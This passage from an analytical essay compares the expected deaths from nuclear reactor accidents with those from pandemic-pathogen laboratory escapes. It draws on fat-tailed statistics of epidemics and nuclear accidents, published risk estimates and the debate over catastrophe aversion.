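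To find the average, we can split the tail into bands of 100,000 to 1 million deaths, 1 million to 10 million, and so on, then add up each band's typical toll multiplied by its probability. Each band has ten times the deaths of the one before. At α = 2, it has a hundredth of the probability, so it contributes a tenth as much, and the contributions add up to α*u*/(α − 1), which is 200,000 deaths. At α = 0.6, it has a quarter of the probability, so it contributes two and a half times as much. At α = 1, every band contributes the same amount. In these last two cases the average is infinite, because the bands never end and their contributions don't shrink.

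If epidemic deaths have an infinite average, the average of the events so far never settles down, because sooner or later a new event outweighs most of the earlier ones. This can happen even though each epidemic kills a finite number of people.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Cutting off the tail at the world's population makes the average finite, but if the tail exponent α is below 1, that average depends heavily on the cutoff.

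| Largest possible toll | Average at α = 2 | Average at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 200,000 | 2.1 million |
| 800 million | 200,000 | 5.3 million |
| 8 billion | 200,000 | 14 million |

When α = 2, the maximum possible death toll hardly affects the average, but when α = 0.6, raising that maximum tenfold multiplies the average by about 2.5. With α = 0.6 and a maximum of 8 billion deaths, about 95% of the epidemics in the tail would kill fewer people than the average.

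### Seventy-two epidemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, fitted this kind of tail to 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million, more than 60 times as high. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for 39% of deaths on the list, and without it the mean would be 3 million. The list includes about 133,500 deaths from COVID-19, the toll when Cirillo and Taleb wrote in April 2020. Using the World Health Organization's later estimate of 14.9 million would raise the mean only to 5.1 million.

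If the true average were finite, the largest epidemic's share of total deaths should shrink towards zero as the list grows. Cirillo and Taleb found no sign of this. They fitted a tail to the deadliest third of the epidemics, those that killed more than about 200,000 people. They report ξ = 1.62, where ξ is 1/α, so α is about 0.62. Taken literally, an α below 1 means the average is infinite.

However, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.52 and a 95% interval for ξ of roughly 0.6 to 2.6. The data therefore do not rule out a finite average, which requires ξ below 1. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could point to a finite average, but they argue that the variance would still be infinite, as it is whenever ξ exceeds 0.5, so a sample average would remain unreliable.

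Since deaths cannot exceed the population, they also calculated a bounded average. They first replaced each death toll *y* with

*z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *y*)/(*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll considered and *H* is the world's population, then 7.7 billion. This barely alters the tolls on the list. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. Near the limit it stretches them enormously, so that the death of 99% of humanity becomes 35 billion and the death of everyone becomes infinity. A Pareto tail can fit the stretched numbers without contradiction, because they have no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail, converted the results back into real deaths and took the average.

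The estimated average for epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. When smaller epidemics were included, the estimated average was 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in the record. According to this analysis, the simple average of past epidemics is too low because the list is too short to include the worst possible ones.

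### Is the tail really a Pareto?

The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that the data can support these conclusions. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution could fit them equally well. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and the average is always finite. The log-normal fits the 21 largest epidemics no better than the simpler Pareto tail does, but it fits significantly better once the smaller ones are included.

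The estimate of α also increases with the threshold chosen for the start of the tail. Corral gets 0.34 if the tail starts at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 if it starts at 360,000, and more than 1 for the very largest epidemics. (Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 comes from a slightly more flexible formula.) If the tail were truly Pareto, the estimate should level off as the threshold rises, but it keeps increasing, as it would for a log-normal distribution.

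Even a finite average can be several times higher than the record suggests. Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached this size killed 21 million people on average. The fitted log-normal distribution gives 109 million, which Corral considers exaggerated.

The list of epidemics is also poor. Most of it comes from Wikipedia, and it contains only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Corral names ten missing Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20%, and by dropping up to seven epidemics at a time, and ξ stayed above 1. But dropping epidemics at random cannot correct for a list that already over-represents large ones. If chroniclers tended to record great plagues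 and ignore lesser ones, the tail will look fatter than it is.

There is still a theoretical reason to expect a fat tail. In the simplest model of contagion, outbreak sizes follow a Pareto tail with α = 0.5 when the reproduction number is exactly 1. People take more precautions as deaths mount, which may push the reproduction number of large epidemics towards 1. Corral finds the argument reasonable but points out that it does not strengthen the historical evidence.

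### The same tail with different limits

Even if α is 0.62, the average depends on how the limit is imposed. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, argues that Cirillo and Taleb's transformation has no physical justification. An unlimited Pareto tail gives some probability to death tolls above the world's population, and the transformation moves all of that probability to just below the limit. In a simplified version that moves it to exactly 8 billion deaths, about one in 700 of the epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people would kill everyone. These extinctions alone would add 11 million deaths to the average.

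Corral compared several alternatives. All of them use α = 0.62 and epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths.

| Treatment of the largest epidemics | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| Excess probability placed at exactly 8 billion | 30 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 27 million |
| Sharp cut-off at 8 billion | 18 million |
| Gradual fading on a scale of 8 billion | 16 million |
| Gradual fading on a scale of 800 million | 6.6 million |
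| Gradual fading on a scale of 80 million | 2.7 million |
| Average of the recorded epidemics | 14 million |

The record is little help in choosing between them. The first three differ noticeably only for epidemics with more than a billion deaths, and a list of 72 epidemics has about a 1% chance of containing one. Corral expects the true limit to be well below the world's population because epidemics rarely reach everyone. A limit that low would favour the lower figures.

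Corral concludes that calculating the average is pointless and that analysts should use other measures of risk. The probability of exceeding a particular death toll is much more stable than the average. The first and third methods in the table give averages of 30 million and 18 million, but the chance that one of these epidemics kills more than 100 million people is 2.1% under the first method and 2.0% under the third.

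### From deaths per epidemic to deaths per year

Cirillo and Taleb's average is per epidemic. To compare it with the harm per laboratory-year or reactor-year, an analyst also needs to know how often epidemics happen.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated the tail exponent using records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because vaccines and new treatments later changed how epidemics ended. For the 182 epidemics with good enough records, they calculated intensity by dividing deaths by the world's population and by the length of the epidemic. This measure has no fixed upper limit, so it avoids the argument over caps. The tail exponent was 0.71, close to Cirillo and Taleb's figure despite the different data and measure.

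Marani and colleagues assumed that the number of epidemics per year changes over time but the distribution of their intensities stays the same. Under that assumption, they estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has varied between about 0.3% and 1.9% since 1600. The chance was about 1 in 91 when that pandemic struck and is about 1 in 400 now. It would rise to 1 in 127 if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades.

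Based on reported deaths, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about every 59 years. Marani and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people without lockdowns and other measures, and that an epidemic of that intensity should occur only every 209 years.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues go much further and estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur on average in less than 12,000 years. Killing half of humanity in a year would be about 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. With an exponent of 0.71, an event 90 times larger is about 24 times rarer, which lengthens the average wait from 400 years to roughly 10,000. But no epidemic on record comes near that intensity, so the result depends entirely on the curve continuing in the same direction beyond the data.

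### An average of 2.5 million deaths a year

An analyst can simulate epidemics instead of extending a curve. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, does this for new influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Its computer model follows each disease as it spreads around the world, allowing for travel, vaccines and each country's preparedness. Across 100,000 simulations of the coming year, respiratory epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people. Haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola added only 26,000 deaths to that average.

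| Yearly chance | Deaths reached or exceeded |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 20 | 5.6 million |
| 1 in 100 | 68 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220 million |

In nine years out of ten, the epidemics that begin kill fewer than 1,400 people. About half of the simulated epidemics kill 120 people on average and contribute almost nothing to the total number of simulated deaths. The 1.4% that kill more than 50 million people account for 68% of those deaths. In a 2023 working paper, Madhav and colleagues note that ordinary lower respiratory infections kill about 2.4 million people, similar to the simulated annual average for epidemics, but do so every year.

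The simulated tail is much thinner at the top than the historical ones. In the simulation, the toll in a 1-in-1,000 year is 3.2 times the toll in a 1-in-100 year, which matches a Pareto tail with α = 2 over that range. With α = 0.6, it would be 46 times as high. The thinner tail makes the average more stable, but it follows from assumptions about how deadly new viruses can be and how people respond to them. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that a massive pandemic could bring much stronger countermeasures, or a collapse of society that made it far worse.

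One study estimates a 2–3% yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, for which it cites 6.5 million reported deaths. In the study's own results, however, a 2–3% yearly chance corresponds to roughly 22 million to 35 million deaths, and the chance of a pandemic with more than 8 million deaths is 4.5% a year. The most likely explanation is that the simulations also count unreported deaths.

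The model excludes laboratory accidents, so its estimate of the natural toll can serve as a baseline for them. Klotz's higher estimate of 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year comes to about 120,000 a year across the 14 institutions he counted, which would add about 5% to the natural toll. Lipsitch and Inglesby's corrected upper estimate of 1.6 million per laboratory-year comes to about 22 million a year across the same institutions, nearly nine times the natural toll.

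### Fukushima and the other 173

Nuclear accidents also have a fat tail, at least when measured by cost. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) analysed an enlarged version of Sovacool's list of 174 events at nuclear power stations and related facilities between 1946 and 2014. They estimated each event's cost in 2013 dollars, including property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost production and $6 million for each death. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

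Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million became less common over time. By 2014 there were two or three a year for every 1,000 reactors, or about one a year worldwide. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the loss distribution became fatter. Before 1980, the probability of a loss fell quickly as its size increased, while later losses fit a Pareto tail with α of about 0.55.

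Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small events may also have lowered the median. A statistical test shows that the periods before and after the accident differ by more than chance would explain, but it compares the whole distributions, not just their tails. The evidence that extreme accidents became worse comes from very few events, above all Chernobyl and Fukushima.

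As with epidemics, the average depends on the limit assumed for the worst possible loss. Wheatley and colleagues estimate an average loss of $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. With α = 0.55, raising the limit tenfold should multiply the average by about 2.8, to roughly $4 billion. The published figure would fit a lower α. Under either limit, most years cost far less than the average.

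They also calculated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, but they warn of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". No reactor has suffered core damage since they published. That is a weak test of the forecast, because it gave only even odds and because an accident can be expensive without damaging the core.

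### Dragon-kings

Some accidents may be too large to fit even a fat-tailed distribution. Sornette calls such events dragon-kings and proposes that they have a different cause from smaller events, such as a chain of failures that becomes uncontrollable once it passes a certain point. If so, an analyst who fits a curve to the smaller events will underestimate the largest ones.

The best evidence that the largest accidents form a separate group concerns radiation. Wheatley and colleagues used a magnitude scale on which each step means ten times as much radiation. Of their 15 events above magnitude 3.5, four lie close together between magnitudes 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet site where nuclear waste exploded in 1957. The tail fitted to the other events predicts only about one above magnitude 7. A model with a separate group for the largest accidents fits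 significantly better (p = 0.04), and under it each of the four has at least a 94% probability of belonging to that group.

This result rests on only four accidents. The cost also does not always match the size of the release. Three Mile Island and Kyshtym both did less financial damage than would be expected from the radiation they released. In the cost data, the three largest events since 1980 stand out less clearly, with p-values around 0.1, and Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that a single Pareto line still describes them well.

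Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, report significant outliers in both nuclear accidents and epidemic deaths. They also show that outlier tests are very sensitive to the curve chosen for the ordinary events, and can easily mislead if that curve is wrong. In Corral's analysis of epidemics, by contrast, α rises with the threshold, which means that the largest epidemics are smaller than the rest of the tail would predict.

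### Similar exponents, different limits

The tail exponent α is 0.62 for epidemics and 0.55 for nuclear accidents, which means that a few events dominate the total in both records. The similar values don't mean that the events are equally harmful, because the epidemic exponent describes deaths and the nuclear exponent describes dollars.

Cost is a poor guide to the deaths caused by a nuclear accident. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, Fukushima cost more than five times as much as Chernobyl, but on the linear model of radiation risk it would cause no more than about a fifth as many deaths. The cost of an accident depends on the value of the land nearby, how much of it the authorities evacuate and how thoroughly they clean it up. Costs could therefore have a fat tail even if deaths do not have an equally fat one.

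Wheatley and colleagues imagine a nuclear accident that makes New York or Zurich uninhabitable and costs up to tens of trillions of dollars, or at least 60 times as much as Fukushima. The world's population is also about 60 times the death toll of the Black Death, so nuclear accident costs and pandemic deaths could exceed their worst recorded levels by similar factors.

A reactor can release only the radioactive material it contains, so an analyst can reasonably cap the deaths from a reactor accident at a figure far below the world's population. Such a cap is much harder to justify for a new pandemic pathogen. Even a reactor accident ten times as deadly as the World Health Organization's cancer agency projects Chernobyl to be would kill 160,000 people, about a hundredth of the estimated toll of COVID-19.

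The tail exponent estimated from past epidemics should not simply be applied to laboratories either. Cirillo and Taleb's data cover natural epidemics, many of them bacterial diseases that antibiotics can now treat. An influenza strain that researchers have selected because it spreads well is not representative of the pathogens that caused those epidemics.

### What a quiet record is worth

When losses have a fat tail, the average of past events is usually below the true average, because most records are too short to include the very large events that contribute most to it. In the earlier example, with α = 0.6 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, there is a 59% chance that ten epidemics would all kill fewer people than the true average.

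The simulations by Madhav and colleagues show the same problem in short historical records. Events that happen less than once in 200 years contribute 40% of the simulated average of annual deaths. A 50-year record has a 78% chance of containing none of these events, so an analyst who relied on it would probably miss a million expected deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues also fitted a curve to real outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals, using data from 1970 to 1995 and then extending the period to 2010 and to 2020. With each extension, the tail became longer and the average rose. They think this is probably both because outbreaks are getting worse and because a larger sample gives a better picture of the tail.

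In February 2011, for example, the nuclear power industry had more than half a century of records. The Fukushima accident a month later more than doubled the average cost per accident.

A record with no extreme events is some evidence of a thinner tail. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether α is 2 or 0.6, and learns that none of 20 epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths killed more than 10 million. The chance of such a record is 99.8% if α is 2 and 27% if α is 0.6, so by Bayes' rule the odds shift towards the thinner tail by a factor of less than four. A single epidemic above 10 million would shift them towards the fatter tail by a factor of more than 600. The exact sizes of the smaller epidemics would give the analyst more evidence, but only if the tail keeps the same shape beyond them.

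That assumption is especially doubtful for laboratories. In the simplest model of contagion, a pathogen with a reproduction number well above 1 either dies out after a few cases or infects a large part of the population, with little in between. All the undisputed escapes of contagious human diseases ended after a few cases, so their sizes are almost no guide to how many people would die in an escape that spread widely.

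## A laboratory-year beside a reactor-year

Reactor-years and laboratory-years are natural units for comparing harm because regulators license reactors and laboratories individually, but they represent very different amounts of activity. A large reactor supplies about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a big city, while only ten people have access to Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. The choice of unit can therefore determine which looks more dangerous.

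### The choice of unit

Suppose a year of work in one influenza laboratory causes eight expected deaths, the low end of the range from Gryphon Scientific's figures, and a year of running one reactor causes one. Klotz counted only 14 such laboratories, whereas 415 reactors are in operation, so the laboratories would cause 112 expected deaths a year worldwide and the reactors 415. The rate per facility is more useful for deciding whether to allow another laboratory or reactor, and the worldwide total is more useful for deciding which of the two needs more attention.

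Dividing by the number of workers makes the activity with more staff look safer. With ten workers in the laboratory and, say, 500 at the reactor, the laboratory would be 400 times as dangerous per worker. A rate per worker can also mean the danger to the workers themselves. Cohen and colleagues point out that regulators, funders and laboratory managers sometimes pay too little attention to the risk to society, as opposed to the risk to one laboratory and its staff.

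Energy researchers usually divide harm by output, measured in gigawatt-years. A gigawatt-year is the electricity a large power station produces by running at full power for a year. Research has no such unit, so this rate can compare a reactor with a coal mine but not with a laboratory. The choice of unit matters even within the energy industry. Boccard (2018), in *Safety along the energy chain*, found that countries differ less in accident deaths per head of population than in deaths per unit of energy. One likely reason is that countries with more dangerous mines and pipelines use less energy per person.

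The rate also depends on which accidents are counted. On the website Visualizing Energy, *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, many at experimental reactors, and calculates a rate of one per 1,900 reactor-years. Counting only the three accidents at power stations gives one per about 7,000 reactor-years.

### How to read an F–N curve

An F–N curve shows how often accidents of different sizes happen, which an average does not. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis is *F*, how often accidents kill *N* people or more. An accident that kills 100 people also counts as one that kills at least ten, so the curve never rises from left to right. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the number by ten, so that common small accidents and rare large ones fit on one graph. Some governments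 draw legal limits on the same graph.

The curve shows how often accidents reach a given death toll. Analysts can draw it from historical accidents or calculate it with a probabilistic safety assessment, according to *Accident Risk Assessment*, a short guide from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland. For example, a safety study of the Swiss reactor Mühleberg estimated that an accident with more than 2,000 eventual deaths would happen about once in a million years, according to NEA (2019), a report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. On logarithmic scales, a Pareto tail is a straight line with a slope of −α, so a shallower line means a fatter tail.

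The curve also contains the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths per year = *F*(1) + *F*(2) + *F*(3) + …

This works because an accident that kills three people adds to *F*(1), *F*(2) and *F*(3), so the sum counts it once for each death. On linear scales, the sum is the area under the curve. An activity that has one accident a year, always killing ten people, has a curve that stays at 1 up to *N* = 10. An activity with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people has a curve that stays at 0.00001 up to *N* = 1,000,000. Both curves have an area of 10 under them, but they look very different on logarithmic scales, so it is easy to misjudge expected deaths by eye.

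The curves for reactors and influenza laboratories could meet at 1,000 deaths. On the linear model of radiation risk, Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only power-reactor accidents with projected tolls above 1,000. Two such accidents in about 21,000 reactor-years is a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 per reactor. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of a laboratory's yearly chance of starting a pandemic is the same. The reactor curve stops at Chernobyl's toll, perhaps 16,000, while the laboratory curve stays level up to 20 million. Almost all of the difference in expected deaths comes from accidents larger than any that a reactor has had.

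### Severe accidents across energy sources

The Paul Scherrer Institute has kept a database of energy accidents since the 1990s. It covers every stage from mine or well to power station, because most accidents with fossil fuels happen before the fuel reaches the plant. The latest comparison, Spada and Burgherr's *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition* (2023), covers the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1970 to 2020. For fossil fuels, they counted accidents with at least five deaths: 113 in coal (2,691 deaths), 214 in oil (3,977 deaths) and 127 in natural gas (1,537 deaths). For reactors, they used a simplified probabilistic safety assessment instead of the accident record.

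Oil, coal and gas, in that order, caused the most deaths per gigawatt-year, excluding plants that capture their carbon dioxide. The rates for hydrogen, nuclear power and most renewables were about ten to 10,000 times lower. The EPR, a recent European reactor design, had the lowest rate. When Spada and Burgherr ranked the same technologies by the largest number of deaths in a single accident, nuclear power ranked worst. Coal was second worst because of a 2014 mine explosion in Soma, Turkey, that killed 301 people.

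Part of this reversal comes from the method. The death toll for the worst nuclear accident is calculated and includes cancers that would appear decades later, while the toll for the worst coal accident comes from a real event and includes only immediate deaths. Spada and Burgherr note that a calculated dam failure can be about as deadly as an accident at an older reactor, although the worst dam accidents on record in these countries have been far smaller. A technology with a mild record can therefore look much more dangerous once analysts include accidents that have not happened. The same difficulty applies to laboratories.

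Their estimates for smaller industries are rougher. Hydropower had too few severe accidents to analyse, so they counted every fatal accident and multiplied the death rate by 45%, the share of those accidents that were severe. This understates the death rate from severe accidents, which cause a larger share of deaths than of accidents. The 16 hydropower accidents killed 116 people. If seven were severe, the other nine killed at most four people each, or 36 in total, so the severe ones caused at least 69% of the deaths. The error is too small to change hydropower's place below fossil fuels.

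The new comparison leaves out poorer countries, where accidents are more common. The NEA gives older figures from the same database, for 1969 to 2000, in deaths per gigawatt-year.

| Energy source | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 0.157 | 0.597 (China, 1994–1999: 6.169) |
| Oil | 0.132 | 0.897 |
| Natural gas | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Hydropower | 0.003 | 10.285 |
| Nuclear, immediate deaths only | 0 | 0.048 |
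| Nuclear, with projected cancer deaths | No severe accident | 13.9 to 51.2 |

Outside the OECD, nuclear power is either the safest source in the table or the most dangerous, depending on whether we include the projected cancers from Chernobyl. The higher rates are partly due to dividing all of those deaths, including deaths in OECD countries, by the small amount of nuclear electricity that non-OECD countries had produced, about 650 gigawatt-years. NEA objects to applying these rates to OECD reactors, which have safer designs and stricter regulators. The table omits air pollution because it comes from normal operation. NEA cites an estimate that outdoor fine particles caused 960,000 early deaths in 2000, and attributes about 30% of this pollution to energy.

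### The two side by side

For reactors, one can divide the deaths from past accidents by the 21,000 reactor-years of operation. IARC projects 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl. For Fukushima, the linear model gives about 2,500 deaths from radiation, and Japan's official count adds 2,300 from the disruption. The total is 20,800, or about one death per reactor-year. A higher count uses Fairlie's 40,000 for Chernobyl and the top of the range for Fukushima. The lowest count comes from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. *What are the effects of nuclear accidents?* (2021) gives 46 deaths so far at Chernobyl and none at Fukushima, and leaves out projected deaths.

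For influenza laboratories, each estimate multiplies the yearly chance of a pandemic by its death toll. Fouchier gave no toll, so the table uses about 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths, calculated from the infection and fatality rates in Lipsitch and Inglesby. Their uncorrected article gave 2 million to 1.4 billion. The last column multiplies each rate by 415 for reactors and by 14 for influenza laboratories.

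| Estimate | Calculation | Expected deaths per facility-year | Expected deaths per year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors: World Nuclear Association | 46 ÷ 21,000 | 0.002 | 0.9 |
| Reactors: typical safety assessments | 16,000 × 1 in 1 million, to 16,000 × 1 in 100,000 | 0.016 to 0.16 | 7 to 66 |
| Reactors: record with projected deaths | 20,800 ÷ 21,000 | 1 | 410 |
| Reactors: record with the highest projections | 45,500 ÷ 21,000 | 2.2 | 900 |
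| All high-containment laboratories: recorded deaths, 2000–2021 | 8 ÷ 80,000 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Influenza laboratories: Fouchier | 20 million × 1 in 400 billion, to 1.6 billion × 1 in 33 billion | 0.00005 to 0.05 | 0.0007 to 0.7 |
| Influenza laboratories: Gryphon Scientific | 4 million × 1 in 500,000, to 80 million × 1 in 75,000 | 8 to 1,100 | 110 to 15,000 |
| Influenza laboratories: Klotz, 2019 | 290,000 × 1 in 2,700, to 23 million × 1 in 2,700 | 109 to 8,700 | 1,500 to 120,000 |
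| Influenza laboratories: Lipsitch and Inglesby | 20 million × 1 in 10,000, to 1.6 billion × 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1.6 million | 28,000 to 22 million |

The row for safety assessments assumes that a large release is ten times less likely than core damage and always kills as many people as Chernobyl. Even the worst accidents in such studies add little to the expected toll. Sornette and colleagues cite a maximum of about 100,000 later deaths with a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, which comes to 0.001 expected deaths per reactor-year. The row for all high-containment laboratories uses the eight deaths that Garbuglia and colleagues cite and assumes that 3,625 laboratories operated for all 22 years. This estimate is only a rough guide, because some of the infections happened in ordinary laboratories and many others probably went unreported.

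By recorded deaths alone, a year in a high-containment laboratory is about a twentieth as dangerous as a reactor-year. Once both sides include modelled deaths, the comparison depends on which estimate of laboratory risk is right. Fouchier's highest figure still makes a laboratory-year about a twentieth as dangerous as a reactor-year, while the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby makes it 2,000 times as dangerous.

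If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, a laboratory is as dangerous as a reactor when its yearly chance of starting one is 1 in 20 million. At the select-agent infection rate of 0.2% a year, the two break even at one pandemic for every 40,000 infected workers. Gryphon's figures imply one for every 250, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's imply at least one for every 20. Fouchier's range, one in 33,000 to one in 400,000, includes the break-even point. By his figures, his laboratory is far safer than a reactor mainly because he also expects less than one infection in a million years.

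That advantage would disappear at the higher end of Fouchier's range if staff overlooked one infection in 20. The risk would become 1 in 13 million a year, or 1.5 expected deaths with a toll of 20 million, which is slightly worse than a reactor. The reactor figure could also change, since it depends mostly on one accident. An accident ten times as deadly as Chernobyl would raise it from one to about nine deaths per reactor-year, close to the bottom of Gryphon's range.

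Natural epidemics are a useful yardstick for the worldwide totals. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, they kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about 6,000 times the expected toll from reactors. The low estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby would add about 1% to the natural toll, and their high estimate is nine times as large as that toll. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take a different route to a worldwide figure. They assume that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States, so they multiply Gryphon's American risk by four. For accidents alone this gives a 0.008% to 0.4% yearly chance of a pandemic. With 4 million to 80 million deaths, the expected toll is 320 to 320,000 a year, or at most 13% of the natural average. (They then double the probability to allow for deliberate misuse.)

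### A decade without a pandemic

No pandemic is known to have started in one of these 14 laboratories. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing one every year, the chance for all of them together is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4% a year

Over ten years this rises to 13%, so the laboratories would still have an 87% chance of causing no pandemic. Suppose someone initially thought the 0.1% estimate and Fouchier's were equally likely. After ten years without a pandemic, Bayes' rule would lower the probability of the 0.1% estimate only from 50% to 47%. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, or 214 years for these laboratories, to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

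Some higher estimates are easier to test. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used the NIAID infection rate, which gave a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker-year. If each of the 14 laboratories had the equivalent of five full-time workers, they would accumulate 700 worker-years in a decade. At 0.6%, the chance of no pandemic in that time would be only 1.5%, so experience is strong evidence against that figure. At 0.05%, the chance would be 70%.

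Infections are a better test than pandemics because they should happen more often. Fouchier reports that a decade of transmission studies with many influenza strains produced no recorded infections. At the NIAID rate, we would expect about seven infections over 700 worker-years, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 1,000. At the select-agent rate, we would expect 0.3 infections over 140 laboratory-years, with a 76% chance of none. The absence of recorded infections is therefore evidence against the NIAID rate for this kind of work, but these calculations overstate its strength because the staffing is a guess and not all 14 laboratories were working for the whole decade.

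A laboratory-year without a reported infection is evidence of safety only if the laboratory would have noticed an infection. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection, and they cite a review that singled out the Netherlands for inadequate reporting. Regular blood tests would help settle the argument more than another decade without a pandemic would.

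Reactors have about 150 times as much operating experience as these laboratories would gain in a decade, including three accidents with core damage. An estimate of one death per reactor-year could still be off several-fold, mostly because the effects of small doses are disputed. No comparable operating record limits how far off the laboratory estimates could be.

### What the table leaves out

The ranges in the table do not show how likely each estimate is to be right. Someone who is 99% sure of Fouchier's figures, and gives the other 1% to the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, should expect about 20 deaths per laboratory-year (1% of 2,000). That person would have to be 99.95% sure of Fouchier's figures to expect one death, the same as for a reactor-year.

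Counting only deaths also leaves out much of the harm from a nuclear accident, including thousands of thyroid cancers that doctors treated successfully and land that people had to leave. Wheatley and colleagues included some of this harm in their estimate of average yearly losses, $1.5 billion to $5.5 billion, or about $4 million to $14 million for each of some 400 reactors. At their value of $6 million per life, this equals 0.6 to 2.3 deaths per reactor-year. Including these losses could double or triple the estimated harm from a reactor. That increase would be tiny beside 2,000 deaths, but it would make a laboratory compare even better with a reactor on Fouchier's estimate. A pandemic would also do great harm besides the deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention non-fatal illness, economic damage, lost education and a loss of trust in science, but they include none of these in their estimate.

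The projected deaths from Chernobyl are spread over many decades, while an influenza pandemic would kill most of its victims within a few years and could make people sick faster than hospitals could treat them.

A reactor accident does most of its damage within a few hundred kilometres, often to people who used the reactor's electricity. Chernobyl, however, also exposed people in many other countries to small doses of radiation. A pandemic that started in a laboratory would also reach countries that have no such laboratory and had no say in whether the work went ahead.

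## Whether expected deaths should decide

Suppose a government has to permit one of two equally useful activities. One kills 1,000 people every year in separate small accidents. The other usually kills nobody, but each year it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10 million people at once. Both have 1,000 expected deaths a year, so a government that decides by expected deaths alone would have no reason to prefer either, though many people would strongly prefer one.

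A laboratory that works with potential pandemic pathogens resembles the second activity. A reactor falls somewhere in between, because its worst accidents are rare but much smaller than a pandemic. Using expected deaths to compare the two depends on five premises:

1. Every death counts the same, however many people die together.
2. The probabilities are good enough to use.
3. The average exists.
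4. Tiny probabilities count in full proportion.
5. Nothing matters beyond the deaths counted.

### Ten million deaths at once

Someone who prefers the thousand separate deaths to the gamble, although the expected deaths are equal, has what economists call catastrophe aversion. One way to build it into a calculation is to count an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^γ instead of *N*. With γ = 1, this gives ordinary expected deaths. With γ = 1.2, the gamble scores

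10,000,000^1.2 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 25,000

while the thousand separate deaths still score 1,000, so the gamble looks 25 times as bad. With γ below 1, the gamble looks better than the separate deaths.

The best argument for the extra weight is that losing many people together causes further harm. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, imagines a remote village with two doctors, where one doctor's death would be a tragedy and the death of both a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. A defender of expected deaths can reply that the calculation should include the people who die later because there are too few doctors or farmers left. That seems better than choosing an exponent, which would add the same penalty whether the victims all lived in one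 country or in a hundred.

Officials have often assumed that the public wants large accidents to count for more. In 1975 the NRC wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones. In *Estimating Farmer’s risk aversion*, Momal (2014) traces a similar idea to the early days of nuclear safety.

The psychologist Paul Slovic's studies of dread seemed to support this assumption. In surveys he summarised in 1987, students and members of a women's civic group each ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The public's answers reflected how uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic each activity seemed. But Slovic and colleagues had already argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no formula based on *N* captures this reaction, because people treat an accident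 as a signal of future trouble. Three Mile Island, for example, killed nobody outright but alarmed the public far more than most fatal train crashes do.
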